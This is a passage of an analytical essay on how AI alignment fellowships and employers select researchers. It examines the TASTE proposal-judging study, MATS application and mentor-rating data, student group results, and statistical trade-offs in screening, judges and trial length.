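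The 92 pairs in the final test come from the clearest cases, where one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and scored them at least two points apart. That researcher's preference counted as the correct answer. Other researchers' scores matched it in 77% of the 85 pairs that didn't produce ties. For this figure, Baig and colleagues often had to compare scores from two different people, each of whom had rated only one of the proposals. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

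The 77% figure is therefore an estimate of how often alignment researchers agree when one of them sees a large, clear difference, not of how often they agree in general. Two of the ten researchers supplied 65 of the 92 labels, so the test largely reflects those two researchers' preferences.

If every pair has a right answer and researchers' errors are independent, 77% agreement means each researcher is right about 87% of the time. By the same calculation, 53% agreement means each is right about 62% of the time, so people who agree only slightly more often than chance may still judge better than chance. But if the researchers share a mistaken view of good research, they could agree 77% of the time and be wrong about most pairs. Nobody carried out the proposed research, so there are no results to check their judgments against.

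The 53% may understate how much these researchers would agree about real applicants. The proposals all came from one model and had passed several rounds of filtering, so they probably differed less in quality than fellowship applications do. The researchers also had little time, and one commenter on Baig and colleagues' forum post doubted it was enough to form a considered opinion. But mentors reading hundreds of applications don't have much time either.

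A small trial suggests that the problem also occurs when real projects are selected. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues submitted two proposals to a meeting that was choosing projects for Anthropic's fellows, without telling the selectors that AI had written them. One came last. The other ranked 37th out of 74, among proposals by researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute. Nobody noticed that a model had written either.

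### When models try to match the judges

Claude Fable 5 did best of the models Baig and colleagues tested, matching the labels 60% of the time, and most others were close to 50%. With 92 pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%. The lowest score was about 41%. If that wasn't chance, the model detected real differences between the proposals but tended to choose the ones the researchers liked less.

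There is some evidence that models and researchers weigh criteria differently when judging proposals. Baig and colleagues had five models rate the proposals for importance, tractability and novelty. The models' own preferences correlated with their importance ratings at 0.56 to 0.83. The researchers' labels correlated with those importance ratings at only 0.07 to 0.23, but with the models' novelty ratings at 0.36 to 0.51. A model could fail the test because it judges research poorly, or because it gives importance more weight than these researchers do.

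Models do much better when they are judged by experimental results rather than by agreement with researchers. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight fixed research problems and measured how much computing they needed to reach a given score. A separate AI agent wrote all the code, so only the choice of experiments mattered. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing as the best human attempt. Choosing experiments for a given problem is easier than choosing the problem, so the result doesn't contradict the TASTE results. But it means low agreement with researchers is weak evidence that a model, or an applicant, lacks taste.

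### What is peculiar to alignment

Most of the disagreement among alignment researchers seems to be the kind that occurs wherever people judge new research. After discussion, confident researchers agreed about 68% of the time, which is close to how often machine learning researchers agree with their co-authors about their own papers. Initial agreement was lower, at 53%, but there is no equally hurried study of similar proposals in another field to compare it with.

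The causes of disagreement are also mostly familiar. Baig and colleagues recorded the researchers' discussions and had a model classify 129 disagreements by their main cause. In about a third of them, someone misread the proposal, found it confusing or didn't know about earlier work. In another 21%, the researchers weighted importance, tractability and novelty differently. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that NeurIPS reviewers disagree for a similar reason, because the review form asks them to combine rigour, clarity, originality and significance into one score.

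The largest group, at 23%, came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise or how future AI systems would behave. Scientists in every field make predictions like these, but they can usually find out later who was right. Alignment researchers can test whether a technique generalises to today's models, but they may not learn for years whether it will work on a system far more capable than any that exists. Until then, researchers who disagree can go on mentoring and rating fellows according to their own views.

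TASTE probably understates this difficulty, because its ten judges and the proposals they scored all came from the most experimental part of the field. The proposals covered methods for controlling and supervising models and for studying misbehaviour in the laboratory. Nobody has run a similar test in which theorists such as Wentworth and experimentalists such as Nanda score the same newcomers.

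## What fellowship data from alignment show

The largest public set of selection data in alignment comes from MATS. In May 2026 MATS compared applications to its recent cohorts with which applicants mentors chose, how mentors rated them as fellows, and whether they published. Most of the results support a weaker conclusion than the one MATS draws, though they seem at first to count against tests and in favour of admitting widely.

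### Where the figures come from

The analysis is a set of 31 short reports on cohorts 6 to 10, the last of which started in summer 2026. The reports are unsigned, and MATS does not mention them where it explains its selection process to applicants. They seem to come from inside the organisation, because they draw on individual application files and describe the same 120 fellows and 100 mentors that MATS announced for that summer.

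The technical notes to MATS's *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* cite a file of instructions for Claude, so an AI agent probably did much of the work. The written summaries sometimes disagree with the tables, which are the safer guide. According to the summary of MATS's *D4 — Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships*, applicants for policy work whom mentors ranked had visibly higher scores on a writing test than those whom mentors didn't rank, but the table gives both groups the same mean (3.2) and median (3.5).

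About 2,200 applicants competed for about 120 offers in MATS's cohort 10. Selection had three stages: screening by a language model, grading by a language model against rubrics, and ranking by mentors. For experimental research, MATS combined the grades into a composite score weighted 50% on research skills, 35% on technical execution and 15% on soft skills.

Before cohort 10, streams reviewed their own applicants, with some central review in cohort 9. Mentor ratings existed only for cohorts 6 to 9 and the composite score only for cohort 10, so nobody could yet know whether the composite score predicts how well fellows do.

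### A coding test that predicts admission but not ratings

MATS used to give applicants a timed programming test from CodeSignal, a company that sells such tests to employers. MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares the scores with admission decisions and with mentors' later ratings.

| Cohort | AUC for predicting admission | Correlation with mentor ratings | Fellows with both scores |
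|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.71 | −0.11 | 57 |
| 8 | 0.70 | −0.18 | 70 |
| 9 | 0.78 | +0.02 | 71 |

Applicants with higher scores on the coding test were much more likely to be admitted, though the AUCs are slightly inflated because MATS recorded cheaters' scores as zero. Among those admitted, people with higher scores did not get better ratings. MATS considers this finding robust and recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight.

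The three cohorts combined give a correlation of about −0.09, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.23 to +0.06. Selection alone can produce a correlation close to the top of that interval. In the earlier example of compensatory selection, a measure with a validity of 0.30 correlated at only 0.07 with performance among the people admitted. That is just above the interval, and some noise in the mentors' ratings would bring it inside.

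However, the test in that example had half the weight in the decision, and the coding test seems to have had less. If scores follow a bell curve, AUCs of 0.70 to 0.78 imply that coding scores correlated at roughly 0.35 to 0.55 with the mix of qualities that got people in. In the example, that correlation was 0.71. So selection at MATS should have hidden less of the coding test's value than selection in the example did.

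To estimate how much less, suppose that MATS admitted the top 10% on that mix of qualities, and that the mix correlated with performance at 0.4. If the coding test correlated with performance at 0.3 among all applicants, it would still correlate at about 0.18 among fellows, or 0.13 if mentor ratings have a reliability of 0.5. Both figures are well above the interval. If the test correlated at 0.2 among applicants, the figures for fellows would be about 0.07 and 0.05, which are too small to distinguish from zero with 198 people. The coding test's validity among applicants is therefore probably below 0.3, but it could be nearly as high as that of ability tests in this century's job studies.

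Ratings of separate qualities suggest that selection did distort the correlations between coding scores and ratings. Better coders got lower ratings for commitment to MATS's mission in cohorts 7 and 8 (−0.29 and −0.33) and for knowledge of AI safety in cohort 8 (−0.33). The more likely explanation is that weak coders needed unusual knowledge or commitment to get in and strong coders didn't, since it is hard to see why programming skill would make people care less about AI risk. But coding scores also had slightly negative correlations with ratings of research execution in all three cohorts, even though a coding test ought to help most there.

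When MATS put coding scores into a regression with the other information it had recorded about applicants, the scores' weight was still small or negative, which is further evidence against the test. The regression corrects for selection on anything it includes, but not for selection on the interviews and work tests that streams ran themselves.

The result counts against the strongest claim for tests, that one standard test can rank people who are all good enough to be admitted. It is much weaker evidence about whether the test keeps out people who couldn't do the work. It also undermines one of the arguments MATS staff made in the dispute over its cohorts, that rising coding scores are a sign that fellows have improved.

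MATS has since changed the test. According to MATS, applicants for experimental research in winter 2027 who advance far enough in the process take a three-to-five-hour coding assessment. This assessment may predict ratings better or worse than the old test did.

### How much the whole application predicts

MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports a regression of mentor ratings on several application features at once. For cohort 7, the five features were the coding score, the applicant's level of education, and counts of their skills at each of three levels of experience. For cohorts 8 and 9, MATS added its reviewers' scores for research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation to work on AI safety.

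| Cohort | Fellows | Features | Variance explained | Expected from noise alone | Variance explained, adjusted for noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 57 | 5 | 8% | 9% | None |
| 8 | 67 | 9 | 34% | 14% | 23% |
| 9 | 55 | 9 | 26% | 17% | 12% |

The last two columns are not in MATS's report. A regression with *k* features and *n* people explains about *k*/(*n* − 1) of the variance even if every feature is a random number, because its weights fit chance patterns in the data. For cohort 9, that is 9/54, or 17%. The last column uses the standard adjustment for this, 1 − (1 − R²)(*n* − 1)/(*n* − *k* − 1), where R² is the share of variance explained.

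MATS writes that application features explain less than 25% of the variance, but its table shows 34% and 26%. MATS's *Part C — Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* repeats the claim and gives smaller samples for cohorts 7 and 8 (37 and 58 fellows). The adjusted figures are below 25%, so the claim is about right.

MATS concludes that selection from applications is "fundamentally noisy". This fits the case for admitting widely, but 23% and 12% are better results than they sound. They correspond to correlations of about 0.48 and 0.34, while the correlation between structured interviews and job performance is 0.42. Weights fitted to one small cohort would predict less accurately in the next, and a common formula for that loss lowers the correlations to about 0.4 and 0.2. The correlations would probably be higher among all applicants, because the people studied had already passed a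 demanding selection process.

The figures for fellows are too low to show how well an application separates good applicants from bad ones, so they need correcting for selection if a programme wants to know that. They are roughly right as a measure of how well it can rank the people near the top, and they leave most of the variation in ratings unexplained. MATS expects fine distinctions within the top fifth of applicants to be largely guesswork, which is a fair reading of the data from cohorts 7 and 9.

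The reviewers' four scores alone gave the most consistent result. In MATS's *C5 — Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*, they explained 16% of the variance in ratings for 86 fellows in cohort 8 and 18% for 59 fellows in cohort 9. After the same adjustment, both figures are 12%, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.35. A language model's count of each applicant's skills explained 5% and 6%, hardly more than random numbers would.

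People who read the files closely therefore learned something from them that a count of skills did not capture. This supports using past record, if someone with judgement assesses it. It also mildly supports expert judgement in general, though MATS's central reviewers are not the rare judges of research taste whom Yudkowsky or Wentworth has in mind. MATS points out that the comparison is unfair to its newer rubric, which uses much more than a count of skills. But it had not run the full rubric on the older applications, so in cohort 10 it replaced human grading with a method whose link to performance it had not tested.

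References added little to predictions of fellows' ratings. In cohort 9, the 32 fellows with a referee from an AI safety organisation had an average rating of 7.65 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the other 54. MATS's *D3 — Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* shows that this information did not improve predictions once the model included the reviewers' scores. Fellows with a referee from academic machine learning had lower ratings than the others (7.18 against 7.67), but with seven types of referee, one difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

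This is compatible with what employers told MATS, that endorsements from colleagues they trust are their best evidence about a candidate. The analysis recorded only where a referee worked, not what the referee wrote or whether the mentor knew the referee.

### What a mentor's rating measures

All of these results depend on the mentor evaluations, in which mentors rate fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. In MATS's *D5 — Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, a general factor accounts for 60 to 69% of the variation in the four ratings, depending on the cohort. If the ratings were unrelated, no factor would account for much more than 25%.

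MATS attributes this to a halo effect, in which a mentor's overall impression of a fellow influences every rating. But good fellows may actually be good at most things, which would produce the same pattern. Either way, the four ratings give little more information than one would. A test of a specific skill can predict them only to the extent that the skill shaped the mentor's overall impression.

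To tell a halo effect from real ability, MATS would need a second mentor's independent rating of the same fellow. It already has some of these ratings, but it averaged them when a fellow had more than one evaluation. Comparing them would give at least a rough estimate of how much mentors agree, which would show how much of the unexplained variance in the last table is noise that no selection method could predict.

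Fellows also write a research plan during the programme, which reviewers grade. MATS's *D6 — Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports correlations between these grades and mentor ratings of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in cohorts 7, 8 and 9, or about 0.13 overall. If both measured the same quality equally well, each would have a reliability of only 0.13, so they probably measure different things. The most recent rubric puts more emphasis on reducing risk from AI, which a mentor who mainly wants good experiments may not consider. Neither measure is obviously the better criterion, and selecting fellows who score well on one would do little to raise scores on the other.

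Nobody can use the ratings to check whether selection has improved, either. MATS's *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* finds them very stable, averaging 7.20, 7.34, 7.16 and 7.52 in cohorts 6 to 9. Its summary puts the share of fellows rated at least 8 out of 10 at around 25 to 35% throughout, but its table shows 25% in cohort 8 and 40% in cohort 9, the first cohort with any central review.

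That rise is larger than chance would usually produce. Central review may have helped, or the ratings may have risen only because different mentors gave them. Stable ratings would be just as hard to interpret, since a mentor who has come to expect more will give a better fellow the same 7. MATS infers from the stability that the applicant pool probably limits quality more than the rubric does, but it can't establish this from these figures without ratings of the applicants it rejected.

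### Publications

Publications avoid some of the problems with ratings, and MATS reports better results in predicting them. For each of four cohorts, MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* fits a model that predicts which fellows later published at least one paper. The AUCs range from 0.72 to 0.78, but MATS measured them on the same fellows it used to fit the models and warns that they are probably optimistic.

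The models may have no predictive value. The last column of this table gives a rough estimate of the AUC each model would reach if its predictors were random numbers, assuming five predictors for cohorts 6 and 7 and nine for cohorts 8 and 9.

| Cohort | Fellows | Fellows who published | AUC of MATS's model | AUC expected from noise alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 42 | 26 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| 7 | 26 | 18 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
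| 8 | 21 | 10 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| 9 | 87 | 13 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Except in cohort 8, the model did about as well as random numbers would. Its AUC for cohort 8 was lower than that, perhaps because MATS filled in missing answers with averages, which gives a model less to fit. The applications may still contain useful information about who will publish, but these AUCs are not evidence that they do.

The models also seem to leave out the more successful fellows. MATS keeps a separate list of fellows who took the funded extension, and for cohorts 6 to 8 the models appear to cover only those who did not. In those cohorts, 115 of the 154 extension fellows had published (75%), compared with 55 of the other 90 (61%). The problem with cohort 9 is that its fellows had had only about six months to publish.

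MATS recommends keeping its reviewers' score for publication record because it contributed most to the models for cohorts 8 and 9. The recommendation is sensible, since people who have already published are presumably more likely to publish again, and the score is one of four that, as a set, predicted mentor ratings. But the publication models add very little support for the recommendation or for any of the four views.

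### Predicting whom mentors choose

For cohort 10, MATS could check its scores only against mentors' choices. Among all 1,683 applicants for experimental research, the composite score had an AUC of 0.82 for predicting which ones at least one stream would rank. Among the 791 whose applications reached the mentors, the AUC was 0.68.

The first figure is partly circular because MATS had used the composite to decide whose applications mentors would see, so most low scorers had no chance of being ranked. Range restriction biases the second figure in the opposite direction. If mentors had seen every application, the AUC would probably have been somewhere between the two.

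MATS chose the composite's weights by judgement, and they matter little. In MATS's *A3 — Are the composite weights right?*, weighting the five components equally gives the same AUC (0.67 or 0.68) as the official formula. Weights fitted to mentors' actual choices reach 0.71, but this was again measured on the data used to fit them.

Individual streams' rankings often differed from the composite. MATS's *Part D — Convergent & exploratory analyses* reports a median correlation of about 0.20 between the two, with some streams above 0.5 and others negative. Interpretability streams favoured mathematics and research skills, while control and oversight streams favoured software engineering and soft skills.

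Mentors might disagree with the composite because they notice things a rubric misses, or because they rank people by personal taste. Data on how fellows later performed could distinguish the two explanations. If fellows tended to do well when a stream had ranked them much higher than the composite did, that would be some of the best evidence for expert judgement in alignment.

The same limitation applies to the AUC of 0.63 for the research-taste test, in which applicants assessed a hypothetical research direction. *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that at least one stream ranked 47% of applicants in the top tier and 12% of those in the bottom tier. The test scores had almost no correlation with the composite (0.03), so the test measures something the composite doesn't. Adding the test to the composite improved predictions more than adding any other signal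 examined in MATS's *A2 — Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*, but it only raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.67, and the interval for the improvement just includes zero.

This is weaker evidence than it looks for trial tasks, or for the idea that a test can capture research taste. Streams chose whether to use the test, and those that did probably looked at the results. If mentors rely on a test when they rank people, it will predict their rankings even if it measures nothing useful.

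MATS flagged 24 applicants for misusing AI on the test, and they scored 64.2 on average, almost the same as the top tier's 64.4. Applicants could apparently get an excellent score for research taste by using a language model, so the test was useful only as long as MATS could catch those who did. Streams ranked only three of the 24 flagged applicants.

MATS had one measure from outside its own process. Selected applicants to a large stream run jointly by Anthropic and OpenAI complete a five-hour research engineering task at home. Among the 87 who finished it, MATS's *A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* finds a correlation of 0.05 between the composite and the task score. The coding test's correlation with the task score was 0.15, and neither figure is distinguishable from zero.

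This result fits the view that a few hours of real work reveal what an application can't, but is weak evidence for it. The 87 had already passed several rounds of selection, which can lower a correlation, and the interval for the composite runs from −0.17 to 0.26. A low correlation between two measures also doesn't show which is better. The stream clearly trusted the task, since the six people it made offers to averaged 31.8 points, compared with 22.2 for the 80 it rejected after seeing their work. Six fellows are far too few to show whether that trust was justified.

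MATS also advanced 14 applicants whom the composite would have rejected, because their coding scores were in the top 10%. This resembles the exploration that Li and colleagues recommend. Streams ranked five of these applicants and none of the 14 lowest scorers who had advanced normally. From this comparison, MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* concludes that the exception added clear value.

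The comparison group is poor. Its members had an average composite of 0.06 on a scale of 0 to 4, so they probably advanced for reasons unrelated to experimental research. The strong coders averaged 2.55, slightly above everyone else at that stage. Streams ranked 19% of all the applicants at that stage and 36% of the strong coders, but there were only 14 strong coders, so their true rate could be anywhere from 16% to 61%. Admitting a few people against the rules is still a good way to find out what the rules miss, and MATS will learn more if it tracks how those people do as fellows.

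### Two student reading groups

Student groups in effective altruism run a much simpler kind of fellowship, in which participants meet regularly to discuss readings. Some of these groups score applications, and two have checked whether the scores predicted anything.

*Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive* compares application scores with how engaged participants later became in the group, and finds that the scores predicted engagement poorly. One reader thanked the organisers for publishing a negative result, especially since other groups may have followed their earlier advice on selection. Another objected that the analysis doesn't show the selection criteria were unhelpful.

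The objection has some force, although Yale's selection was much milder than MATS's and didn't reject the large majority of applicants. If a group admits the top 40% on a score with a validity of 0.30, the correlation among those admitted falls to about 0.17. An 80% chance of detecting that correlation would require about 260 participants, many more than a student reading group has in a year. The result is therefore good evidence only against a strong relationship, since a modest one could easily have gone undetected.

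The group at the London School of Economics, which rejected about 60% of its applicants, got a more positive result. Its scores predicted performance after admission moderately well, though only some of the criteria contributed to this. It measured performance by how engaged participants were and how productively they contributed to discussions. The organisers acknowledged that they had little data, but some of the results were statistically significant. If applicants could make up for a low score on one criterion with a high score on another, the criteria that seemed useless among participants may still have helped with selection.

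Neither study measured research ability. Engagement is closer to a measure of whether someone will stay in the field, which depends more on interest than on skill. The Yale result supports wide admission, which is easy for a reading group because an extra participant needs only a seat and some of the facilitator's attention. One participant in the discussion of the Yale study would still have kept a minimum standard, to exclude anyone hostile enough to spoil the group for the others, but doubted that an application would reveal who they were. The London result supports scoring applications, as do the reviewers' scores at MATS. In both places, the method that worked was to have a person read what applicants had written and done.

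## What the evidence implies for fellowships and hiring

Even when a careful reader can predict something about an applicant, the selector has to decide how sure to be before saying yes. That depends on how bad it would be to accept a weak applicant or reject a strong one, which differs between a fellowship and a permanent job.

### What each kind of mistake costs

A fellowship that accepts a weak applicant loses a limited amount. At MATS's rates, the stipend for 12 weeks is about $18,000, and a mentor who gives an hour a week loses 12 hours. The placement then ends without anyone having to dismiss the fellow. Rejecting a strong applicant may be a much bigger loss, but staff don't find out what that person would have done. Because they see only the mistakes they make by accepting people, they probably become more cautious than they should be.

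Programmes can't see when they have wrongly rejected a capable applicant, but they can reduce the harm. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Żurek suggests telling applicants when they met the standard but were turned down for lack of room. She also suggests letting people who nearly got into one programme go straight to the interview stage of another, which depends on programmes trusting each other's judgement.

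In a small organisation, a bad hire can use up senior researchers' time as well as money. Employers told Teichman that a senior researcher can supervise only a few junior people before the quality of supervision drops. They hire very selectively because they have no spare supervision for someone who turns out to be a poor choice. In a team of six with one senior researcher, a new hire who needs constant help takes that researcher's time away from the other four.

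Suppose a good fellow or hire brings a gain of 1 unit, a weak fellow a loss of 0.2, and a bad hire a loss of 2. Accepting someone is worthwhile if their chance of being good exceeds the loss divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. That threshold is 17% (0.2/1.2) for the fellow and 67% (2/3) for the hire. These values are invented, but they show why a small employer can reasonably leave a post open when the best candidate has a 50% chance of working out. A fellowship with an available mentor and an empty place would need a much better reason to reject someone with the same chance.

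Employers can overdo this caution, since leaving a post empty also does harm. One experienced professional went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. By then, strong candidates are likely to have accepted another job. *Utility Analysis Methods for Personnel Selection* (Gempp, 2026), a manual for software that estimates the value of selection methods, includes a correction for declined offers, because if the best candidates are the most likely to decline, the people who accept are worse on average than the people who received offers. An employer that adds stages to choose better candidates can therefore lose some of that gain when the best ones decline.

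### More places or better selection

A programme with money to spend might admit more people or try to choose them better. For example, a programme with the usual 2,000 applicants, 100 places and a selection validity of 0.2 could double its intake to 200, or keep 100 places and raise the validity to 0.4.

The averages below use the formula from the first example. *Continuous and monetary utility* traces that formula to the psychologists Naylor and Shine. *Taylor-Russell and the Thomas-Owen-Gunst multivariate extension* gives the calculation for counting the best people.

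| | 100 places, validity 0.2 | 200 places, validity 0.2 | 100 places, validity 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average performance (standard deviations above the pool) | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.83 |
| Admitted from the true top 5% (100 applicants) | 10 | 19 | 19 |
| Admitted from the true top 1% (20 applicants) | 2.6 | 4.5 | 5.3 |

For a programme that values its average fellow, improving selection is clearly better than doubling the intake, because doubling slightly lowers the average. The two options are nearly equal for a programme that values its best few fellows. Each admits about 19 of the 100 excellent applicants, though better selection does slightly better among the top 20.

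Doubling the intake takes more resources, though: another 1,200 hours of mentoring and about $1.8 million in stipends. If the programme can't find more good mentors, it can't double the intake. Mentoring was already a constraint on early schemes. *Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline* describes one in which Evan Hubinger of MIRI spent seven hours a week in the first stage alone, talking to each of 14 participants for half an hour.

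The same 1,200 hours would give each of 400 shortlisted applicants three hours of an expert's time. It is uncertain whether this would double the validity, and a programme that already selects well has less room to improve. Extra places make more sense for a programme that has spare mentors and continues to support the fellows who do best.

Both options are worth more when applicants differ more. Schmidt and Hunter point out that the relevant spread is among applicants, which is larger than the spread among people who already have the job. If a few researchers produce most of what matters, a programme can gain more from either option than these standard deviations suggest.

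### Where to make the first cut

A large programme cannot interview 2,000 applicants, so it needs a quick first screen. To work out how many people the screen should reject, suppose it has a validity of 0.3, a later interview or task has a validity of 0.5, and their errors are unrelated. The programme fills its 100 places using both scores, each with its best weight.

| Applicants who reach the second stage | Excellent applicants among the final 100 |
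|---|---|
| 2,000 | 27 |
| 1,000 | 27 |
| 400 | 24 |
| 200 | 20 |
| None (screen only) | 14 |

Rejecting half the applicants at the first stage barely reduces the number of excellent people selected. It removes about a quarter of the excellent applicants, but most of those had such low first scores that they would have missed a place anyway. Cutting interviews from 1,000 to 400 loses about three excellent people, which many programmes would accept. With fewer than 400 interviews, the first-stage screen starts to determine who gets a place, and it isn't good enough for that.

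MATS's data are consistent with this. Mentors almost never ranked applicants with the lowest central scores, and MATS recommends a firm cutoff at about the 30th to 40th percentile of applicants who now reach mentors. A language model also advised on which applicants suited which streams, and it was useful for ruling people out but nearly useless for picking them. According to MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* (2026), streams almost never ranked applicants the model would have rejected, but they ranked only about 3% of those it would have advanced.

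These figures measure agreement with mentors, who may have missed good people, so a minimum score should have exceptions. Fourteen applicants had failed MATS's central stage but had trained in Nanda's programme, and 57% of them ended up ranked, mostly by Nanda, who had seen their work. When a programme has direct evidence of an applicant's work, that evidence should override a score from an application form.

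Letting a model reject applicants without human review is controversial. Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reports that AI removed half the applications from cybersecurity researchers before any person had read them. The table suggests that a screen can reject half the pool while losing few strong applicants, but it assumes that the screen's errors are random. A model that misreads unusual careers will consistently reject people who have them, and several programmes may use the same model. Staff can check for this by reading a random sample of the rejected applications. If they read 200 and would have advanced none, they would probably have advanced fewer than 1.5% of all those rejected.

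### Rules, discussion and the number of judges

*Compensatory versus multiple-hurdle selection simulation* describes full compensatory selection, in which every applicant completes every measure. This uses all the information but is expensive. The alternative is a series of hurdles, and Gempp's manual includes a design in which the combined score on a few cheap measures decides who gets the interview. For fellowships with thousands of applicants, the best compromise seems to be to add up the scores within each stage and use the total to decide who advances. A separate minimum for a quality makes sense only when lacking it would disqualify an applicant, such as being unable to program in a stream that consists of running experiments.

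A fixed rule should determine each applicant's total score. The exact weights matter little, as MATS found when equal weights did as well as its own. A rule treats the last file of the day like the first, and it leaves a record that can later be compared with results. If a committee decides by discussion instead, nobody can reconstruct what it selected on, which is the information needed to correct for range restriction.

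Discussion did little to make reviewers agree at NeurIPS, and in TASTE it helped only the strongly confident. Discussion is more useful before anyone reads an application. After a technical hiring round failed, one industry manager found that the panel members had different ideas of a strong candidate, which the final score had hidden. Before the next round, they wrote down the criteria and compared them two at a time to agree on how much each mattered. The manager thought this conversation was more useful than the scores.

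Discussion can also catch factual errors, such as the misreadings behind some of the disagreements in TASTE. So judges could score alone, discuss only the applicants on whom they differ widely, revise their scores if they wish, and then apply the rule. An employer with three finalists has more reason to discuss them at length, because the person hired will work with the judges, but it should still collect the scores first.

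The figures below can help decide how many judges to use. They show the effect of averaging independent judges' ratings if one judge's ratings have a validity of 0.2 and a reliability of 0.3.

| Judges | Validity of the average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.33 |
| Unlimited | 0.37 |

Adding a second judge raises validity more than adding any later one, and no number of judges alone brings it to 0.4. Adding a work sample with a validity of 0.3, whose errors are unrelated to the judges', raises the validity for four judges from 0.29 to 0.40. A fellowship might therefore use two judges for everyone it shortlists, add two more for people near the cutoff, and spend the rest of its budget on work samples. For a permanent job, four judges for every finalist is a small expense.

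### How long a trial to run

The employers Teichman cites gave advice that seems to conflict. Some thought three months was too short, while others wanted four-week trials so they could screen four to five times as many people.

Either a few long trials or many short ones can be the better choice. If an organisation can supervise four people for three months or 16 people for a month each, and all of them look equally promising at the start, the best of the 16 will be on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of the four 1.03 above it. The short trials therefore produce the better hire on average if they predict later performance more than 58% as well as the long ones do. In the Dutch admissions study, the short exam predicted first-year grades about 74% as well as the whole first course did, which would be enough. But the extra 12 people would usually come from lower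 on the shortlist, so the short trials need to do somewhat better than 58%.

A month of watching someone work is probably enough to hire a researcher who will run experiments within an existing direction. It is less likely to be enough for one who must choose the direction, because in a month an employer mostly sees where people start, which was Barnes's difficulty. For those posts, employers do better to hire people whom they or a trusted colleague have already watched for longer. The structured mentor evaluations that some employers asked for would help with these hires.

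The probation period at the start of a job is another trial. If an employer could measure performance perfectly and dismissed everyone more than one standard deviation below the average (about 16% of people), the average of those remaining would be 0.29 standard deviations higher. Managers judge performance imperfectly and find it hard to dismiss people, so the actual gain would be smaller.

A fellowship needs much less of a trial before admission because the fellowship is itself a trial. A task of 10 to 20 hours is reasonable once only a few hundred applicants remain, but it is hard to justify for thousands.

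The field as a whole can also select people in stages. *AI safety undervalues founders* argues for wide outreach, with high standards for research grants and second-stage programmes such as MATS. Reading groups and part-time projects can admit many people at little cost, fellowships can admit those who did well, and employers or funded extensions can take the best fellows. This works only if each stage is selective and its organisers share what they learned about participants with the next stage, but extensions currently screen out few fellows.

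### An audit of 17 programmes

All these recommendations use assumed or borrowed validities, because no programme has measured its own among all its applicants. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety, audited what 17 programmes do measure. These included MATS, SPAR and Anthropic's fellowship. She used AI for the initial search, then checked each figure against the programme's own pages.

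| What the programme had published | Programmes, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group or a follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| The full cost of each successful outcome | 1 |
| A response rate for its alumni survey | 2 |
| Caveats next to its main result | 2 |

By her estimate, funders have put at least $70 million into such programmes. AI Safety Camp, the only one that had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full, is among the poorest. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the camp had done so because its fundraising was going badly, and that a large funder, Coefficient Giving, has investigated MATS in detail without releasing the results. The audit therefore shows that outsiders can't check the evidence, but it doesn't show that nobody has looked.

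Thomas-Walters counts MATS among the more transparent programmes, and her criticism of its evidence applies to the rest. MATS's impact report relies on a survey that 46% of alumni answered. In the survey, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. But 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend, and people that motivated might well have found another way into the field. Thomas-Walters worries that MATS is measuring how well it selects people and presenting the result as evidence of how much it helps them.

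She adds that a placement makes the field larger or better only if the fellow would not have got such a post anyway and the employer would not have found someone equally good. Placement figures don't show whether this condition is met. In MATS's 2025 alumni survey, 32 respondents said MATS had given them greater skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional contacts and 21 a mentor's reference. These answers give some reason to take the condition seriously, because a stronger CV may decide which applicant gets a post without changing how well anyone does the work, although it also saves employers some searching.

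### Comparing people on either side of the line

Thomas-Walters proposes a regression discontinuity, the method used in the grant studies of near-misses and near-winners. If a programme accepts everyone who scores at least 70, applicants with 69 and 71 are probably about equally good, but only those with 71 get the fellowship. The analyst plots a later outcome against the score, fits a line on each side of 70, and measures the jump between the two lines at the cut-off, which is the effect of the fellowship on people who only just got in.

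The study's main outcome is whether an applicant works full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision, and its second is whether they have published. Anyone can look up both for most applicants, so the study doesn't depend on rejected applicants answering a survey. The programmes already have the scores, but they would need the applicants' consent or a documented legal basis to use them in the study, because applicants supplied their data for an admissions decision.

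The main difficulty is sample size. If a fellowship raised the share working in the field from 60% to 75%, a simple comparison would need about 150 people on each side of the admission cutoff to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Fitting a separate trend line on each side roughly quadruples the number needed. For summer 2026 MATS made 126 offers and put 63 people on its waiting list, so even the larger programmes would have to pool their data, as Thomas-Walters recommends. MATS also has no single score, and each stream has its own ranking and cutoff.

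A jump would show that the programme helps its marginal fellows, which is what a funder needs to know before paying for ten more places. It would not show whether selection finds the best people, because a programme that accepted applicants in alphabetical order would also produce a jump if the fellowship helped the people it accepted.

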